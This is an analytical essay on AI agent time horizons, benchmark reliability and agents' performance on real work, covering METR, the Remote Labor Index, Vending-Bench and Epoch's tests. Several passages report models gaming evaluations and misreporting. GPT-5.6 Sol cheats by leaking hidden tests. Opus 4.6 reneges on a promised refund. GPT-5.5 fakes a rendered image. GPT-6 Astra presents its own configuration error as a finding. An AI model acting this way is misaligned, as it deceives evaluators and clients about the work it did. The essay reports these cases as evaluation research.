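In a 2025 paper, METR extrapolated to tasks that take a person one month of work, which it counted as 167 hours. A new employee often becomes useful after about a month, so an agent that could do month-long tasks might be able to learn a job as a person does. The researcher Richard Ngo had also argued that an AI would be able to found companies and make new scientific discoveries if it could outperform most knowledgeable people who were given a month for each task. METR's tasks cover only software and research, so its milestone is narrower than Ngo's.

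Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient starting point, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. To find the number of doublings needed to reach 167 hours, divide 167 by the starting horizon in hours and take the base-2 logarithm of the result. This gives log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, for the 50% horizon and log₂(167/3.1), or about 5.75, for the 80% horizon.

| Success rate | Horizon in April 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at 4.3 months each | Date at seven months each |
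|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 5.75 | Spring 2028 | Summer 2029 |

In 2025, METR's central estimate for when AI would reach a month-long horizon (167 hours) at 50% success was mid-2029. METR added that if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued, that horizon would probably arrive in 2027 or even late 2026. The November figures hardly change this earlier forecast. Going from a 40-hour week in November 2026 to 167 hours takes about two doublings, which at 3.6 months each would end in July 2027.

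Because growth is exponential, even a large uncertainty in the starting value shifts these dates by only about a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview, so the high end is more than six times the low end. With doublings every 4.3 months, the low end would put the month-long horizon in October 2027 and the high end in November 2026. The growth rate matters more the further ahead the target is. If the doubling time rose from 4.3 months to seven, the 50% milestone would come nine months later and the 80% milestone more than fifteen months later.

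Either rate could change. METR expected that training models to act as agents, and eventually using AI to automate AI research, would probably speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it. An exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. An S-shaped curve that levels off is harder to rule out because its early part looks exponential. METR had seen no slowdown, and without one it is almost impossible to estimate from the data where such a curve would flatten.

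### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 0.19 times its 50% horizon, or less if the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours. Under the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, the ratio would be 0.32. The agent's success curve is therefore flatter than under that model, with worse results on short tasks and better results on long ones. A ratio of 0.19 corresponds to a slope (β) of about 0.85. With that slope, the agent would succeed on 24% of 64-hour tasks, which are four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under the half-life model.

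Some of this flatness is probably real, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and the failure rate may fall as a task goes on.

The rest comes from how METR fits its curve. Agents occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested the effect in March 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.10 to over 0.22.

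Mistakes in the task lengths have a similar effect. If METR lists an eight-hour task as two hours long, an agent that fails it appears to have failed a fairly short task. The real gap between the two rows of the table is therefore probably smaller than the ten months shown at the faster rate. With a ratio of 0.32, it would be about seven months.

### Too few long tasks, and too few people to time them

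As models improve, estimates of their horizons depend more on the longest tasks, and the suite has few of these. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as already "nearly saturated". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The lower end is about the same as the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier.

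A few tasks can change such an estimate substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR found no sign that it had memorised them, so Opus 4.6 seems simply to have been very good at that kind of problem.

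METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR estimates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three. METR probably overestimated many of the tasks with the longest listed times, which inflates the horizons of the best models. An attempt to correct for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stressed how uncertain the correction was. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't account for the high figures.

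Human failures have the opposite effect. People made 558 attempts at the original suite's tasks of a minute or longer, and only 286 succeeded. METR uses times only from the successes, so it leaves out people who gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

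These changes moved the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task were twice as long as its label, every model's horizon would double and the slope of the line would stay the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which nobody outside METR can test without more data. Because stronger professionals work faster, the hard tasks would then look shorter than they would be for an average professional, and METR would have underestimated recent progress.

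### Sensitivity to the choice of curve

METR also corrected a modelling mistake. Until March 2026, its software penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried about ten other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate each model's slope separately.

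In METR's standard curve, every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises at a roughly steady rate outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

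This could mean that the rapid growth since 2023 came from models crossing an easy stretch, but growth did not slow once they were past it. GPT-4 entered the stretch in 2023 with a horizon of three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it by February 2025 with a horizon of an hour. Opus 4.5 then reached 320 minutes in November 2025, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. If anything, Fithian's result makes progress since early 2025 look more impressive compared with the two years before.

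### Whose hours, and what kind of work?

METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well works much faster. METR checked this on a small set of problems from its own software, where outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents performed as well as one would predict from the contractors' times, but worse than one would predict from the maintainers' times.

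If the same ratio applied to larger jobs, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to one to three hours of an experienced insider's work. Reaching a month of the insider's work would take two to four more doublings than the table allows, which adds 10 to 18 months even at the faster rate. The sample was small, and no one knows whether the ratio grows or shrinks on bigger projects.

Time horizons and their growth rates also depend on the kind of work. METR found that horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, but their lengths differed greatly. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Part of that difference arose because the people who labelled SWE-bench Verified underestimated how long its easiest repairs take a newcomer. In its 2025 paper, METR also rated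 its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

That evidence still came from tasks that a computer could score. The November 2026 update included some that need human judges. In one, agents designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A working week is therefore a fair estimate of the best agents' time horizon on software tasks with a clear test of success, but not on research that depends on judgment.

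### Cheating

A model can also pass a task by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In some tasks, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks such runs as failures, but the result depended almost entirely on whether it did so.

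| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | A 167-hour horizon, at 4.3 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | November 2027 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | December 2026 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

None of the three treatments is satisfactory. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. As a result, the interval for this version extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

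METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It used other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. Because this conclusion relied partly on the trend, it can't serve as an independent check on the trend.

Cheating also depends on the wording of the instructions and the scaffold, so a model's estimated horizon can change without any change in its ability. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspect runs, and human reviewers then decide on each one. Any cheating they miss counts as a success, which is a particular risk on the longest tasks, where a few runs can strongly affect the estimate.

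### Predicting agents from general ability

Another method avoids timing people altogether. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted scores on agent benchmarks from a general measure of how good a model is. They used the ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. The forecast has two steps:

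rating = c × (release date) + d

benchmark score = σ(e × rating + f)

The researchers fit the straight line to the best models at each date. They fit the S-shaped curve to all models with a known rating and score, because even weak models help show how rating and score are related. They then use the line to predict the rating at a future date, and the curve to predict a score from that rating.

Researchers tested the method by fitting it to older models and predicting newer models' scores on six ordinary benchmarks. The typical error was about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the release date. Using a general score computed from several benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but many leading models lacked the results needed to compute it. The tests covered only short periods, in some cases two months, so they show little about how accurate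 forecasts for a year or more would be.

The scaffold made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one for that model. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available. Developers had put much less effort into scaffolds for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and the two forecasts there were closer, at 55% and 66%.

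Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest scores at the start of 2026. That was about six points below the higher forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because their method didn't account for models trained to reason at length before answering.

The forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 0.73 in January 2026, on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts, and a score of 1 around December 2026. METR's published results give pass rates instead of scores, with the pass mark set at the average result of people who worked for about eight hours. Opus 4.5 passed one of the five RE-Bench tasks in the current suite every time, another half the time, two a quarter of the time and the last one never. That fits a score somewhat below expert level. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was passing the other four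 tasks in 86% to 100% of runs. Agents therefore seem to have reached expert level about ten months before the central forecast. This was within the 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so the forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so this method can estimate when agents will master a given set of tasks but not how they will do on longer ones. Some forecasters now combine the two approaches by using a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, to predict its METR horizon.

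Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such converted horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.3 months per doubling, and OpenAI's gap widened between June and October 2026. The converted figures are extrapolations, and the companies did not use METR's tasks or human times, so some of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of measurements.

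## How much does success on tests tell us about real work?

A benchmark checks a result against conditions set in advance, but an employer or client can also reject work because it is ugly, hard to maintain or irrelevant. Since 2025 several groups have asked people to judge output that computers had already scored, or have given agents whole projects to complete. Agents did much worse by these standards than their test scores suggested, though some of the gaps have since narrowed.

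### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified resembles real programming in most respects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was repaired, then writes a patch, or set of changes to the code. A computer checks the patch, without human review, by running tests that the old code failed and the repaired code should pass, along with tests that the old code already passed.

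In a real software project, a maintainer reads each proposed change, or patch, and decides whether to merge it into the program. In August 2025, METR compared this standard with automatic tests on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff judged none of its patches ready to merge. The code often worked but lacked tests of its own, broke formatting rules or was of poor quality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard, about a third of the time the whole job would take. The agent's work therefore had some value, even though it would have failed review.

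That study covered only one model, and METR's own staff did the judging. METR (2026) published a larger study in March, in which four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches, written by five models to fix 95 faults. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The corrected maintainer scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores, with a standard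 error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the difference was 35 points.

Some rejected patches were only untidy, while others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the fault. The mix of problems changed from model to model, reflecting progress that a single pass rate doesn't show. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were in code quality alone, whereas the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

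It is unclear whether the gap was growing. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR thought better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, more than a year before the leading models of December 2026.

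OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also reject a repair that works equally well, because developers write them to check one particular repair. Epoch AI considers 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified flawed. But when METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid patch for only one of 27 faults. Overly strict tests therefore offset very little of the gap in this sample.

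### Developers working with AI

An agent can be useful without finishing a job alone. In a talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR contrasts tests of what AI completes by itself with experiments on what developers achieve when they are allowed to use it in their normal work.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized experiment to test whether AI makes experienced developers faster. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, usually a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

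The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising now that it knows how many patches maintainers would reject even though they pass the tests. These developers also knew their code very well. Maintainers work much faster on their own code than newcomers do, so help that would save a newcomer hours could easily slow a maintainer down.

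METR began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR did not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken.

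An experiment can miss a large benefit from AI if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the developer's time, but if the developer submits only the five tasks it doesn't speed up, the experiment will find no saving. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it could not say by how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence about developers today, though it is good evidence about experienced maintainers using early-2025 tools.

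### Freelance projects and office tasks

Two tests of professional work appeared in autumn 2025 and seemed to contradict each other. OpenAI published GDPval, whose tasks come from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief, a price and a finished product to compare with the agent's. Details of the index below come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

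| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Human time | About seven hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, building plans, audio, web applications |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation, who did not know which work was AI's | Trained evaluators, who compared the AI's work with the freelancer's |
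| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's work, so that a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The gap seems to depend most on the kind of work. A model can produce a report or a spreadsheet by writing text and code, but to produce an animated advertisement, it must also operate specialist software, look at the result, listen to the sound and keep dozens of details consistent. The standards of success are similar, and differences between models don't explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 alone matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, according to OpenAI, but at a medium reasoning setting completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects.

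The failures and successes on the freelance projects fit this explanation. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early, in 35.7%. In 14.8%, the parts were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape from one view to the next. A project could have more than one fault. The few early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, and some of this work resembles the office work in GDPval.

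Neither test covers a whole job. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, physical work or a long wait to see the outcome. GDPval's tasks come with instructions and source files. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise OpenAI for choosing GDPval's fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are uneven. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to be worth paying for, such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026 but did badly in software engineering, so a model with a high overall score can still be weak in one field.

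Scores on both of the older tests have risen quickly. OpenAI reported 83% on GDPval for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In July, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best score on the Remote Labor Index had reached 16.1%. That score, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was provisional because US export controls had interrupted testing after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the model had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. Its final score in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

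This sixfold rise came from changes to the test set-up as well as better models. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Because the working agents tended to overrate their own output, a separate critic agent inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The update gives no scores for older models under these conditions, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The newer set-up is still more informative about what agents can do with good tools.

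The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then used the judge to evaluate newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it greatly overstated how much they had improved. One project asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this, which requires the same software skills that agents lack. Automatic scores that were accurate for last year's models can therefore become too high as newer models learn to make work that looks finished.

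The length of a freelance project was also a poor guide to whether an agent could do it. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety chose not to calculate a time horizon. Agents could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. An agent that can do a week of well-specified programming may therefore still be unable to do an afternoon's work in another field.

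### Running a shop for weeks

Unlike a freelancer, who hands over a finished product and leaves, a shopkeeper has to live with earlier decisions, deal with customers and notice when money is running out. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work.

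The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that sold online for $15. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It did fairly well at finding suppliers, which is closer to an ordinary search task.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business, and weeks at a loss became rare. Anthropic had also given the agent better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, so the newer models explain only part of the improvement. Customers could still talk the agent into bad decisions. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price on a future date, until an employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures. When the *Wall Street Journal*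 hosted a similar machine, reporters persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Testing agents in a real shop is slow, and no two months are alike, so Andon Labs also built a simulation. In Vending-Bench, published in February 2025, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its vending machine, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread a delivery date, treated the business as closed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context filling up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

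A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Models had become able to stay coherent for a simulated year, but they still earned far less than this. Opus 4.6 also earned some of its money dishonestly, for example by promising a customer a refund and then not paying it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. A real employer would usually assume, without saying so, that this excludes fraud, but the score did not penalise it.

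### Evidence from the newest models

Most of these studies describe models that developers have since replaced, which seriously weakens them as evidence about AI in late 2026. Epoch AI has come closest to keeping up. It describes an approach of picking tasks people really do at work and regularly checking how well AI does them. When its researcher Anson Ho took this approach in February, the agents failed all of the tasks, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

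Epoch published a broader test in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would still have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of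 Epoch's graphic style, but made a chart too cluttered to read easily.

An average of this kind can rise a lot before the work becomes usable, because one unmet requirement can spoil a result, just as one wrong step can ruin a long task. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements would meet all ten only 35% of the time. With a 99% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten 90% of the time. A small improvement in the average can therefore determine whether someone has to check every result.

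Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Removing it lowers the average, because only tasks that the models still fail remain. The 65% therefore understates how much of Epoch's work AI could do. The test is also harsher than a real job because it bans human help, while a new employee can ask a colleague what a good chart looks like.

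Even so, the pattern of failures supports the argument that tests leave out something important. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer a style from examples or exercise judgment. The length of the work alone can't explain this difference. Mantell and Stewart also report on the strategy game Slay the Spire, in which an agent must make a long series of decisions and click the right things on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic level, where leading models six months earlier had struggled to win at all. It won only 17% at the hardest level, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Unlike Epoch's research planning, a game has fixed rules and a clear result.

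People who use the newest models in their own work can be much more impressed. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, tried it on every practical task its writers could think of, and called it one of a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks and quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick calling it "jagged AGI". These judgments are more up to date than most studies, but enthusiasts choose their own tasks, can step in when a run goes wrong, and may overestimate the benefit, as the developers in METR's study did.

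In November 2026, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had recently been released and had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee. The delay between a model's release and a study of it therefore can't fully explain the gap between test scores and real work. However, Epoch is one small research organisation, and its work involves more open-ended judgment than many office jobs.

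The Remote Labor Index has had no comparable update since July, and its best score may be out of date. Poor use of ordinary computer programs was one of the weaknesses behind the failures, and agents have clearly improved at it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such skills, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Demand for freelancers is also changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients were evidently still paying people for this work, but that doesn't show how much of it an agent could have done.

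Agents have become much better at making a basic chart, using a computer and keeping a small shop out of debt. On the latest evidence, they still can't reliably plan a useful experiment, recognise a fault in their own results or match a client's taste from examples. Less is known about work that depends on other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes it, the models Epoch tested worked without help, and the shop experiments with real customers used models that are now at least about a year old.

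## What human work do agents still depend on?

Most tests of agents, including Epoch's, forbid human help. In ordinary use, people help agents constantly, and much of that help comes before the agent starts or after it stops, so benchmark scores don't measure it.

### One change from start to finish

Suppose an online shop that sells only in dollars wants to accept euros and pounds. Its code treats prices as dollar amounts in hundreds of places, so the change is a large but fairly ordinary job for a coding agent.

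Someone has to decide whether a software change is worth making now and what it should include. For example, if a customer pays in euros and returns the goods a month later, the shop could refund the same number of euros or the same value in dollars. Both are easy to program, but the choice depends on consumer law and on what the owners want. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

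The agent also needs information that isn't in the code. An accountant may know that the monthly tax report reads the old price column, though no document mentions it. Someone must supply a test database with realistic orders, and permission to use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 32% of user interruptions in Claude Code were to provide missing technical context or a correction. When Claude stopped by itself, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to ask for a password or other access.

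Agents also depend on people to set up the scaffold. An engineer at the shop might divide the files among several agents, write down the company's coding rules for all of them, and list the commands they may run without approval. Claude Code and similar products supply much of this, but some of the work remains even at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes employees turning to "meta-work", such as building tools to show what their agents are doing and watching over chains of agents.

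While the agents work, a person may need to steer them. For example, if an agent writes code that recalculates prices at the current exchange rate whenever a page loads, a customer's total could change between the basket and the checkout. An engineer who notices early can stop the agent before it repeats the mistake in fifty files. A typical session in Anthropic's data had about four prompts from the user, and each prompt set off around ten actions.

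Steering an agent seems to require knowledge of the subject more than programming skill. Users rated as novices at their task reached verified success, backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Among sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software-related occupations and 29% for everyone else. An accountant who knows the refund rules may therefore direct the agent nearly as well as an engineer. The evidence is imperfect because the model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, and precise instructions may have raised both ratings.

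A reviewer then reads the code and looks for cases the tests missed, such as a "10 off" voucher that is now worth ten pounds instead of ten dollars. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, developers at Google review AI-generated code. Agents and engineers working together also completed one complex code migration, the same general kind of change as the shop's, six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

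The shop still has to put the new code into service. That means merging it with colleagues' edits to the same files, converting years of old orders, and telling the customer-service staff about the new refund rules. Some users prefer to do this work themselves. In 7% of interruptions, they stopped Claude because they wanted to take the next step, such as testing or releasing the program.

If the shop then charges customers twice, somebody has to take responsibility. An agent can draft the apology and repair the code, but it has no money to compensate customers and no professional licence to lose. The company bears the loss, and a manager has to explain why the release went ahead.

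### The people behind the training

Agents also depend on work that other people did months before the shop started using one. People write many of the problems that developers use in reinforcement learning, grade answers that a program can't mark, and build the practice environments where agents learn. An environment for the shop's job might contain a frozen copy of a codebase, a description of the change, tools, and hidden tests that determine whether an attempt succeeded. Its builder also has to find loopholes, since a model that can pass by reading the hidden tests may learn to do that instead of making the change.

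Producing training material is a substantial industry. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other specialists for this work, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. At that rate, the money pays for roughly 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 2,200 eight-hour shifts. A rival, Surge AI, reportedly had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

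The figures are more than a year old, and revenue only roughly indicates the amount of human work. This work is hardest to avoid in fields without automatic tests. In insurance, for example, someone who understands the field has to turn an adjuster's judgment into tasks and marking rules.

### How much human work remains?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Both can be true because a person can determine what a change does without typing any of it. The 88% is a share of changes rather than hours, so a change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that an engineer half rewrote. The human share of the effort could therefore be far below 88%.

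Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development from end to end, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is compatible with people still steering most changes. It is less clearly compatible with "no significant acceleration". Either the lab changed quickly in those weeks or the two statements use different standards.

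A rule known as Amdahl's law explains how AI can write most of the code without speeding up the whole job by much. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

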